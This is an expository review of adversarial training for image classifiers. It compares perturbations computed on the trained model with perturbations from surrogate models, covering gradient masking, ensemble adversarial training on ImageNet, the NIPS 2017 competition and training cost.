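# Adversarial training with perturbations from the model being trained or from a surrogate model: accuracy, cost and transfer

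## What adversarial training is and where its perturbations can come from

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to give the right label even when an attacker has tampered with its input. The trainer slightly changes a training image in a way that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, keeps the correct label, and trains the model on the changed image.

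The trainer needs a model on which to compute perturbations. This can be the model being trained, called the *victim* because attackers will later target it, or another model, called a *surrogate*. Perturbations computed on the victim fit its current weaknesses but become outdated as its weights change, so the trainer has to keep computing new ones. With a surrogate, the trainer can compute and store the perturbations before training starts, but they exploit the surrogate's weaknesses, so how much they help the victim depends on how far the two models' weaknesses overlap.

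### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but looks to a person like a valid input. The perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered input. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence, even though no pixel value had changed by more than about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

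A limit on the perturbation keeps the problem meaningful, since an attacker who may change anything can simply paste in a picture of a gibbon. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, on the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under a budget of 8/255 per pixel, an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

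Such small shifts are dangerous because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies its $n$ inputs by weights $w$ and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum grows by about 4.8, even though each input moves by only about 0.03. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the attacker needs the right direction and can get it from a model's gradients.

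### One gradient step or several

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse at giving input $x$ its correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget on every value:

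$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is a single-step attack, because it uses one gradient computation. For logistic regression, the simplest linear classifier, it finds the worst perturbation in the budget exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the loss may not rise linearly all the way to the edge of the budget. The approximation is often good enough to make undefended networks misclassify images. With a budget of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

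Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual multi-step attack. It takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the projection. For a per-pixel budget, the projection clips any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale), starting from a random point within the budget. Four such steps cover the distance from the original image to the edge of the budget, so the remaining steps can be used to adjust the perturbation.

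Neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To check whether PGD was missing worse ones, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, although the perturbations lay far apart. This is good evidence that more restarts of the same attack would not raise the loss much. As they concede, it does not rule out an isolated, much worse perturbation that gradient methods fail to reach.

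### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the victim's loss most, with the weights held fixed. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. FGSM and PGD both approximate the inner maximisation, PGD more closely. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the min-max formulation unchanged. Some trainers soften it by also training on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked before it became standard, gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version.

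The outer step needs some justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If δ maximises the inner loss, the trainer can treat δ as a constant, and an ordinary training step on $x+\delta$ moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks break the theorem's conditions because their loss functions have kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum, so the theorem gives only loose support even for perturbations from the model being trained. It gives no support for perturbations from a surrogate, because these maximise a different model's loss. A trainer who uses them relies instead on the empirical finding that adversarial examples often transfer between models.

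### Why perturbations transfer between models

Transfer means that an adversarial example computed on one model also fools another. Szegedy and co-workers observed this in 2013, in the work that made adversarial examples widely known. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered image.

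The main explanation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They start from the assumption that the loss is roughly linear over the small region that the budget allows. Write $g$ for the victim's input gradient and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's. The derivation is cleanest when the budget limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the perturbation rather than its largest entry. The best perturbation against the surrogate then has length ε and points along $\hat g$. Applied to the victim, it raises the victim's loss by

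$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon \cdot \|g\| \cdot \cos(\hat g, g)$$

The length $\|g\|$ belongs to the victim alone. A victim with large input gradients is vulnerable to everyone, whichever surrogate the attacker picks. The cosine measures how well the two models' gradients align. It equals 1 when the attacker uses the victim itself, so a cosine of 0.5 means that the transferred perturbation does about half the damage of a direct one. (For a per-pixel budget the algebra differs slightly, but alignment plays the same role.)

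Transfer also depends on the surrogate's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data closely, which this formula leaves out. A complex surrogate tends to have a bumpy loss surface, and retraining it on a fresh sample of the same kind of data shifts the peaks. An attack that climbs one of those peaks exploits a feature of that particular surrogate that the victim may not share. Simpler surrogates have smoother surfaces, and attacks that climb their peaks are more likely to work on other models.

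Experiments on small problems support this. In one set, Demontis and colleagues used images of handwritten eights and nines, trained ten surrogates and twelve victims on separate samples of 5,900 images, and repeated everything ten times. Across the pairs for which they could compute gradients, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error. On Android malware, the correlation was 0.69. The effect of complexity was large for some model types. At a medium budget, attacks from a linear support vector machine (a simple classifier) with a strong penalty on large weights caused an average error of 69% across the victims, compared with 22% when the penalty was weak. For small neural networks, the gap was smaller, at 66% compared with 56%.

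The experiments used two-class problems, and their neural networks had two hidden layers, so the results are weak evidence about today's large image classifiers. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and loss variability are comparable only between models of the same type. The derivation applies more broadly than the measurements, and to defenders as well as attackers. A surrogate's perturbations make hard training examples for the victim to the extent that the two models' gradients align, but that alignment is not guaranteed to last as training changes the victim.

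### Two training loops

Each source of perturbations gives a different training procedure. In the sketch below, `attack` stands for FGSM, PGD or any other method that keeps the perturbation within the budget, and `update` is one ordinary training step.

```
PERTURBATIONS FROM THE VICTIM         PERTURBATIONS FROM A SURROGATE


for each image x, label y:


store[x] = attack(surrogate, x, y)

for each epoch:                       for each epoch:
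  for each batch x, y:                  for each batch x, y:
    d = attack(victim, x, y)              d = store[x]
    update(victim, x + d, y)              update(victim, x + d, y)
```

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a batch is the small group of images that the model processes together. The left-hand loop is the standard one. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) presents it in this form with PGD as the attack. Each update changes the victim, and the next call to `attack` uses the changed model, so the perturbations stay relevant. But the victim also influences the quality of its own training data, which can lead to gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead attacks although nearby inputs still fool it.

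In the right-hand loop the perturbations are fixed, so the victim's training cannot weaken them, but they also don't adapt as the victim changes. A trainer could also freeze the surrogate but rerun the attack in every epoch from new random starting points, which would make the perturbations more varied but require more computation.

Some methods use both sources. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) replace half of each batch with perturbed images. For each batch, they randomly choose whether the perturbations come from the current state of the model being trained or from one of several models that have finished training. They reason that if adversarial examples transfer between models, a perturbation from an outside model is a fair approximation to the inner maximum. They note that the outside models' gradients could be computed in advance for the whole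 training set, although they did not do this in their own runs.

### Attackers, measures and cost

Tramèr and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. A white-box attacker has full access to the victim model, including its weights, and can run FGSM or PGD on it directly. A transfer attacker has no access to the victim's weights or outputs, but may know its architecture and training method. This attacker trains a surrogate on similar data, attacks the surrogate, and hopes the resulting perturbations also fool the victim. A query-based attacker also lacks the weights, but can submit inputs to the victim and see its outputs. If these include a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time, which takes roughly three thousand queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Wiyatno and colleagues reserve the term "black-box"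 for attackers who observe the victim's outputs, while Tramèr and colleagues also apply it to transfer attackers.

A defender may use a surrogate model to generate perturbations for training, and an attacker may use one to generate attacks. An attacker's surrogate that was not used in training is a held-out source, and it gives a more reliable test of robustness than one that was.

The two training loops can be compared on four measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the victim labels correctly. White-box accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the strongest white-box attack that the testers tried. This is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so testing with a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Transfer accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attacks from surrogates, and reports should specify whether it is the average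 over attacks or the worst case. A victim that scores 90% against nine transferred attacks and 20% against a tenth has an average of 83% and a worst case of 20%. Any accuracy under attack also depends on the budget, which often differs between datasets. For example, Wong, Rice and Kolter use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 2/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

The remaining measure is training compute, counted in forward-and-backward passes. The forward pass runs a batch through the network to get the loss, and the backward pass computes the gradients. Ordinary training takes one forward-and-backward pass per batch. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that each attack step adds another, so training on a $K$-step attack takes about $K+1$ passes per batch. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same count but treats it as a minimum,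 because adversarial training may also need more epochs.

The unit is a little rough because an attack step, which needs no gradients for the weights, takes less compute than a full training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses a finer count and estimates that training with ten attack steps takes about 9 times the compute of ordinary training, where the simple rule gives 11.

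Taking perturbations from a surrogate can reduce the number of passes that training requires. Suppose training lasts 100 epochs and the attack takes seven steps. If the perturbations come from the model being trained, each image needs seven passes for the attack and one for training in every epoch, or 800 in all. If they come from a surrogate of the same size, the trainer computes them once and stores them, so each image needs seven passes for the attack and 100 for training, or 107 in all. A trainer who has no suitable surrogate and must first train one in the ordinary way for another 100 epochs needs 207.

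## 2013–2017: Single-step training on the model itself fails, and surrogate models are brought in

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Adversarial training began as a way to improve accuracy on clean images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for small changes $r$ that would make a network give an image $x$ some chosen wrong label $\ell$. To find them, they minimised

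$$c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x+r, \ell)$$

where $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts against it. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, needs many gradient computations per image. They kept a pool of such examples, mixed it into the training images of MNIST (the standard collection of handwritten digits), and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples. A small network trained this way had a clean test error below 1.2%. The same kind of network reached 1.6% with a penalty on large weights alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They gave no error rate for the retrained network under attack.

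Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training networks on each. Perturbations that always fooled one network fooled a network with a different architecture trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network with the same architecture trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the perturbations by more than half raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the enlarged size caused less than 3% error.

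FGSM was fast enough to compute new perturbations at every training update. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of images perturbed using the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of images perturbed using the adversarially trained one.

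The 19.6% error rate is odd because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as much damage as one without, yet the transferred attack caused about 170 more errors on the 10,000 test images than the direct one. Goodfellow and colleagues took their results as a sign that the trained network was more robust. Tramèr and colleagues later cited the same results as an early hint that such networks remain vulnerable to transferred attacks.

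Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took single-step training to ImageNet, with a large image classifier called Inception v3. Plain FGSM caused a problem they named label leaking. A network trained and tested on FGSM images classified 87.0% of the perturbed images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to read the label off the perturbation. They therefore switched to a variant that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

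$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign is there because this step lowers the loss for a wrong label, where FGSM raises the loss for the right one.

Each of 50 machines processed batches of 32 images, 16 of them perturbed. The perturbation budget varied at random up to 16 (on the 0–255 scale), because networks trained on one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. After about 150,000 updates, accuracy under the single-step attack at the full budget was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. But when the attacker took several steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was only 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without benefit.

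They argued that an attacker without access to the weights could not exploit this weakness. In a test on 1,000 images, they kept the perturbed images that fooled one ordinary Inception v3 and showed them to another. FGSM images fooled the second network 56% to 58% of the time, but multi-step images aimed at the least likely class did so only 13% to 15% of the time. The multi-step attacks that broke their adversarially trained network rarely transferred, and the network seemed to resist the single-step attacks that did. They called this "indirect robustness" against attackers who cannot see the model.

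The argument was incomplete because Kurakin and colleagues had not tried a single-step attack transferred from another model to the adversarially trained network. They had computed their single-step test attacks on the trained network itself, and their transfer test had included only models with ordinary training.

### How a model can lower its loss without becoming robust

Tramèr and colleagues filled the gap, and began by asking what single-step training actually rewards. The trainer replaces the inner maximisation with a single gradient step, so the victim only has to do well on the images that this step produces:

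$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y\big) \Big]$$

A sufficiently flexible network can make this quantity small in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss. Or it can change the shape of its loss surface so that the single step no longer finds the damaging images:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

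Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a *degenerate minimum*. For example, suppose a model has a single input that an attacker may shift by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 0.1 after a shift of −8 and 5 after a shift of +8, but a small kink at the starting point makes it rise slightly to the left. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it shifts the input by −8, where the loss is 0.1. The training loss is then as low as it would be for a robust model, although a shift of +8 would fool this one.

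Single-step training can fail because the weights of the model being trained determine both the prediction and the perturbation. Gradient descent can therefore lower the training loss by bending the loss surface close to the training images, which may be easier than moving the boundaries between classes. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

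The degenerate minimum also differs from ordinary overfitting to one kind of attack. An overfitted model would resist its own FGSM images, but those images would still be effective against other models. A model at the degenerate minimum produces perturbations that are weak against all models.

### Evidence of gradient masking on ImageNet

A degenerate minimum can exist without training reaching it, so Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They also trained a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, by the same procedure.

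They first measured how close the single-step attack comes to the worst loss within the budget. Nobody knows the true worst loss for such a network, so they used the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On 1,000 test images, they write, the attack "gets within 19% of the optimum loss" for an ordinary Inception v3, and the figure drops to 7% after adversarial training. They treat this drop as a deterioration and a later rise from 8% to 14% as progress, so the percentages must be the single-step loss as a share of the multi-step loss, rather than the shortfall that the wording suggests. The attack was therefore already a poor approximation on the ordinary network, and adversarial training cut its share of the multi-step loss by almost two-thirds. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

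After adversarial training, the cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3 also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two were nearly orthogonal. A flat loss surface could not explain this, because the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The gradients instead pointed in directions that were unhelpful for an attack.

Transferred attacks are a more direct test. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that gradient masking barely moves the boundaries between classes, so an attacker can still find images the model misclassifies by following another model's gradients.

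Tramèr and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 images with perturbations of up to 16/256 and measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 26.6% under the single-step attack computed on the network itself, and between 35.2% and 36.3% under the same attack computed on each of four other models. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the usual pattern of higher error under the direct attack, at 69.6%, than under the transferred attacks, at no more than 43.8%.

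Adversarial training therefore helped, but much less than it appeared to under the direct attack. Error fell by 43 points under that attack, but only by 7.5 points, from 43.8% to 36.3%, under perturbations from Inception v4, a related network. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against ordinary models, as expected at the degenerate minimum. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3.

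If the misleading slopes lie very close to the original image, an attacker can avoid them by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It takes a random step of size α and then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL})\big)$$

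With ε = 16 and α = 8, the attacker moves every pixel value up or down by 8 at random, then by another 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign. Compared with a single gradient step of 16, this raised white-box error on adversarially trained networks from 26.6% to 64.8% for Inception v3 and from 21.4% to 37.5% for Inception ResNet v2. It did so even though the two moves cancel out for about half of the values, which should make the attack weaker. Ordinary networks also became more vulnerable, though the increase for Inception v3 was much smaller (69.6% to 80.0%), so some roughness in the loss near the data is normal.

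On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random-start attack beat an attack with two gradient steps, which caused 58.3% error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion applies only to this network, because on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 the two-step attack was stronger, causing 41.6% error.

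Masking can also make a network look safe when an analyst uses its gradients to search for perturbations around an image. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations that fooled the network. With larger budgets, the search on the adversarially trained Inception v3 found none for about 80% of the images, but 90 or more for most of the rest. The search relied on the network's own gradients, so it may have found nothing for the 80% simply because those gradients were useless for those images.

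Smaller networks trained on MNIST mostly behaved the same way. In two of the four architectures, the single-step attack's share of the multi-step loss fell to 0% after adversarial training. The other two were exceptions. One randomly dropped some of the input pixels during training, which varied the perturbations from one update to the next, and its share fell only from 25% to 8%. Without the dropped pixels, the share fell to 1%. The other was a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, which made it easier for a single-step attack to approximate.

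The random first step was not enough to fix the problem when they used it for training. An MNIST network trained for 100 epochs on randomised single-step attacks reached more than 90% accuracy against those attacks, but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent robustness of single-step training mainly to gradient masking.

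### Ensemble adversarial training, step by step

One way to close off the degenerate minimum is to use a stronger attack during training, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD, at much higher cost. Tramèr and colleagues instead took part of the perturbations from models that the victim's training could not affect. With two surrogates, the procedure works as follows:

```
choose two surrogates that have finished training

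for each batch:
    source = random choice of: victim, surrogate 1, surrogate 2
    for half of the images in the batch:
        replace x with single_step(source, x)
    update(victim, batch)
```

On average, half of the training images are clean, a third carry perturbations from a surrogate and a sixth carry perturbations from the model being trained. Training can still change that model's loss surface in a way that weakens its own perturbations, but this does not weaken the surrogates' perturbations, so the model has to learn to classify images carrying those correctly. Because the source is chosen at random, the same image also receives perturbations from different sources in different epochs.

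A trainer who stores the surrogates' gradients in advance has to compute new attacks only for the batches assigned to the model being trained. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory during training.

They trained three networks for ImageNet. The first, an Inception v3, had two surrogates: another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, which belongs to a different family of image classifiers. The second, also an Inception v3, had the same two surrogates plus an Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, had an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2 as surrogates. The training perturbations for all three came from the single-step attack aimed at the least likely class.

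No victim was trained only on perturbations from surrogates. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding surrogates to single-step training on the victim, but not whether surrogates alone would be enough.

### A theorem about future attackers

Tramèr and colleagues use domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, to explain why training against a few surrogates might protect a model from an attacker who uses a different one. They treat the images perturbed using each surrogate as one kind of data, and the future attacker's images as the new kind.

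Suppose the victim trains on $N$ images, divided equally among surrogates $A_1, \dots, A_k$. Let $\hat R$ be its average loss on those images and $R^*$ its expected loss on images from a future attacker $A^*$. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$|\hat R - R^*| \le \operatorname{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2\,\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

The last two terms are the usual price of learning from a finite sample. $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily the chosen type of model can fit random labels, and both terms shrink as the training set grows. The discrepancy, disc, does not:

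$$\operatorname{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\sup_{h_1,h_2}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}[h_1 = h_2] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1 = h_2]\Big|$$

For each surrogate, the comparison uses the two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ whose rate of agreement changes most when the future attacker's images replace the surrogate's. If these changes are always small, a model that performs well on the training perturbations will also perform well against the future attacker. Informally, the future attacker must not be much stronger on average than the surrogates used in training.

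The theorem states this assumption but gives the defender no way to check it. Tramèr and colleagues do not estimate the discrepancy for any real pair of models. It is probably large for deep networks, because it is a maximum over every pair of networks of the chosen type, and a flexible type is likely to include two that agree on one source's images and disagree on another's. The discrepancy could then be close to 1, its highest possible value, and the bound would give no useful guarantee of accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues say that stronger guarantees seem unattainable on ImageNet, and they rely on experiments instead.

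### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues generated the test perturbations on three models that had supplied none for training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each model and on the three together, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The last column below gives the highest error under any of the 20. All figures are top-1 error in percent.

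| Model and source of perturbations | Clean | Direct single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, victim only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, victim and 2 surrogates | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, victim and 3 surrogates | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
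| Inception ResNet v2, victim only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, victim and 2 surrogates | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Training with surrogates made both architectures more robust to transferred attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while clean error rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. The gap between the two errors shrank from 14.7 points to 6.8. For Inception v3, training with two surrogates cut the worst transfer error from 40.8% to 34.0%, but clean error rose more, by 1.6 points.

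Direct single-step attacks caused more errors than before, because the models had trained on fewer of their own perturbations. With a third surrogate, the model being trained supplied a quarter of the perturbed batches instead of a third. Error under the direct attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, while the worst transfer error fell by only 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues infer that most of the benefit comes from separating the perturbations from the model being trained, and that more varied perturbations add little. This is plausible, but it rests on one pair of networks in which the number of surrogates and the trained model's share of the perturbed batches changed together.

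The signs of gradient masking also weakened. On the Inception v3 trained only on its own perturbations, the single-step attack had produced 7% of the loss that the multi-step attack did. This rose to 13% with two surrogates and 18% with three, close to the 19% of an ordinary network. An attack with two gradient steps again did more damage than one with a random start. Only a small fraction of images still had many perturbations at right angles to one another.

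The MNIST results are more mixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained each of their four architectures with one surrogate of the same architecture, and again with three surrogates of different architectures. In one architecture, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one surrogate and to 14.5% with three. In the nearly linear network, one surrogate raised it from 32.5% to 38.6%, while three lowered it to 29.8%. The architecture that dropped input pixels had little masking to begin with and gained little.

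MNIST is a poor guide to photographs because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white, so a defender can remove most of a perturbation by rounding them. When Tramèr and colleagues applied this rounding to a network without adversarial training, a multi-step white-box attack caused at most 11.4% error.

### Attackers outside the training set

Ensemble adversarial training did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the network's error under multi-step attacks, and under the single-step attack with a random start, was about as high as that of the network trained only on its own perturbations. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report that under the strongest white-box attack they tried, with perturbations of up to 16/255, an ensemble-trained network had a top-1 accuracy of 1.3%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary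 network.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that such attacks matter to an attacker without the model's weights only if they transfer reliably, which the attacks did not do in their tests. The randomised attack, for example, transferred less well than the plain one. They note that this reasoning does not cover attackers who can query the model, since these could estimate its gradients and then use the randomised attack, but they did not test this case.

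They also left out surrogates trained with multi-step adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues computed attacks on an Inception v3 trained with PGD and an added penalty for giving different outputs for a clean image and its perturbed version. The most damaging attack, a multi-step attack towards a randomly chosen wrong class, cut the ensemble-trained network's transfer accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. The resulting error of 52.9% is about what Tramèr and colleagues found for an undefended Inception v3 under the worst of their 20 attacks, although the two sets of attacks are not directly comparable.

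The theorem's assumption excludes this situation, in which a future attacker is much stronger than the surrogates used in training. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the attack was stronger because the attacker's surrogate had multi-step training. *RobustBlack* (2024) later compared 13 attacks and eight defences on ImageNet. Its results are consistent with this suspicion, since the success of transferred attacks depended significantly on how well the surrogate's robustness matched the victim's.

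The ensemble-trained network still compared well with the alternatives. Its lowest accuracy under any of the transferred attacks that Kannan and colleagues tried was 47.1%, about the same as the 46.7% for the network they had trained with PGD and the extra penalty, and above the 36.5% for one trained with PGD alone. Adding surrogates had therefore improved accuracy on transferred attacks while white-box accuracy on ImageNet remained close to zero, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on which surrogates the attackers used.

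### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS soon tested the method against attacks that its inventors had not chosen. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, invited teams to submit attacks and defences, and ran every attack against every defence. The organisers used new photographs similar to those in ImageNet and kept the 5,000 images for the final round secret. They considered the competition less conclusive than a proof, but much closer to a real attack than a test by a defence's own inventors.

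In the first development round, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. These figures are much higher than the earlier ones partly because the organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network reached 97.9% without any attack. The score was also an average over attacks of very different strength.

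Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the final submissions built on it. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that came first among 107 teams. It used a separate network trained to remove perturbations before classification, and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, two of which had had ensemble adversarial training. Its average accuracy was 95.3% against 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. The runner-up, at 92.4%, randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the published network.

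Publication also helped the attackers, who could now compute perturbations directly on the network that many defences contained. The winning attack, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), computed perturbations on eight models at once. Three of them had been trained with ensemble adversarial training, and a fourth had been trained on its own single-step perturbations. The final round was therefore partly a white-box test for defences built on the published networks.

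The ranking changes if defences are judged by their worst result. The winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case result randomly altered images before giving them to the published network, and its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, but the competition cannot isolate the effect of the training, because the overall winner used it too and the best worst-case defence also altered images randomly.

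Stronger attacks followed within months. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reproduced the competition's top defences and official baselines and tested a new attack on them. The new attack fooled them 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

### The cost of ensemble adversarial training

Stored surrogate gradients should reduce the computation needed for training, because most batches then need no new attack. But Tramèr and colleagues needed 280 epochs to train the ensemble versions of Inception v3, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had trained their Inception v3 for 187.

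A rough calculation, not taken from Tramèr and colleagues, shows how the two effects combine. Single-step training on the victim takes the equivalent of 1.5 forward-and-backward passes over the whole training set per epoch, with 1 for the updates and 0.5 for attacking half of the images. With two surrogates and stored gradients, only a third of the batches need an attack on the victim, so the total falls to about 1.17 passes per epoch.

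| Procedure for Inception v3 | Epochs | Passes per epoch | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 187 | 1.5 | about 280 |
| Victim and 2 surrogates, gradients stored | 280 | about 1.17 | about 329 |
| Victim and 2 surrogates, as actually run | 280 | 1.5 | 420 |

The middle total includes two passes to compute the surrogates' gradients. Using surrogates saved attack passes but required more epochs, so the total was about 17% higher than for training on the victim alone. If 187 epochs had been enough, the total would have been about 220, a saving of roughly a fifth. The calculation treats all models as equally large and leaves out the training of the surrogates, which were already available. It also assumes that the training images stay the same from epoch to epoch, because a stored gradient applies only to the exact version of the image it was computed for.

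The surrogates may not account for all of the extra epochs. Tramèr and colleagues used batches of 16 images per machine, half the size that Kurakin and colleagues had used, because the surrogates took up memory. They attribute the slower training to both the harder perturbations and the smaller batches, and have no run that separates the two. Storing the gradients would remove the need to keep the surrogates in memory and allow the larger batches again. The difference was much smaller for Inception ResNet v2, which took 175 epochs compared with about 160 for a baseline model.

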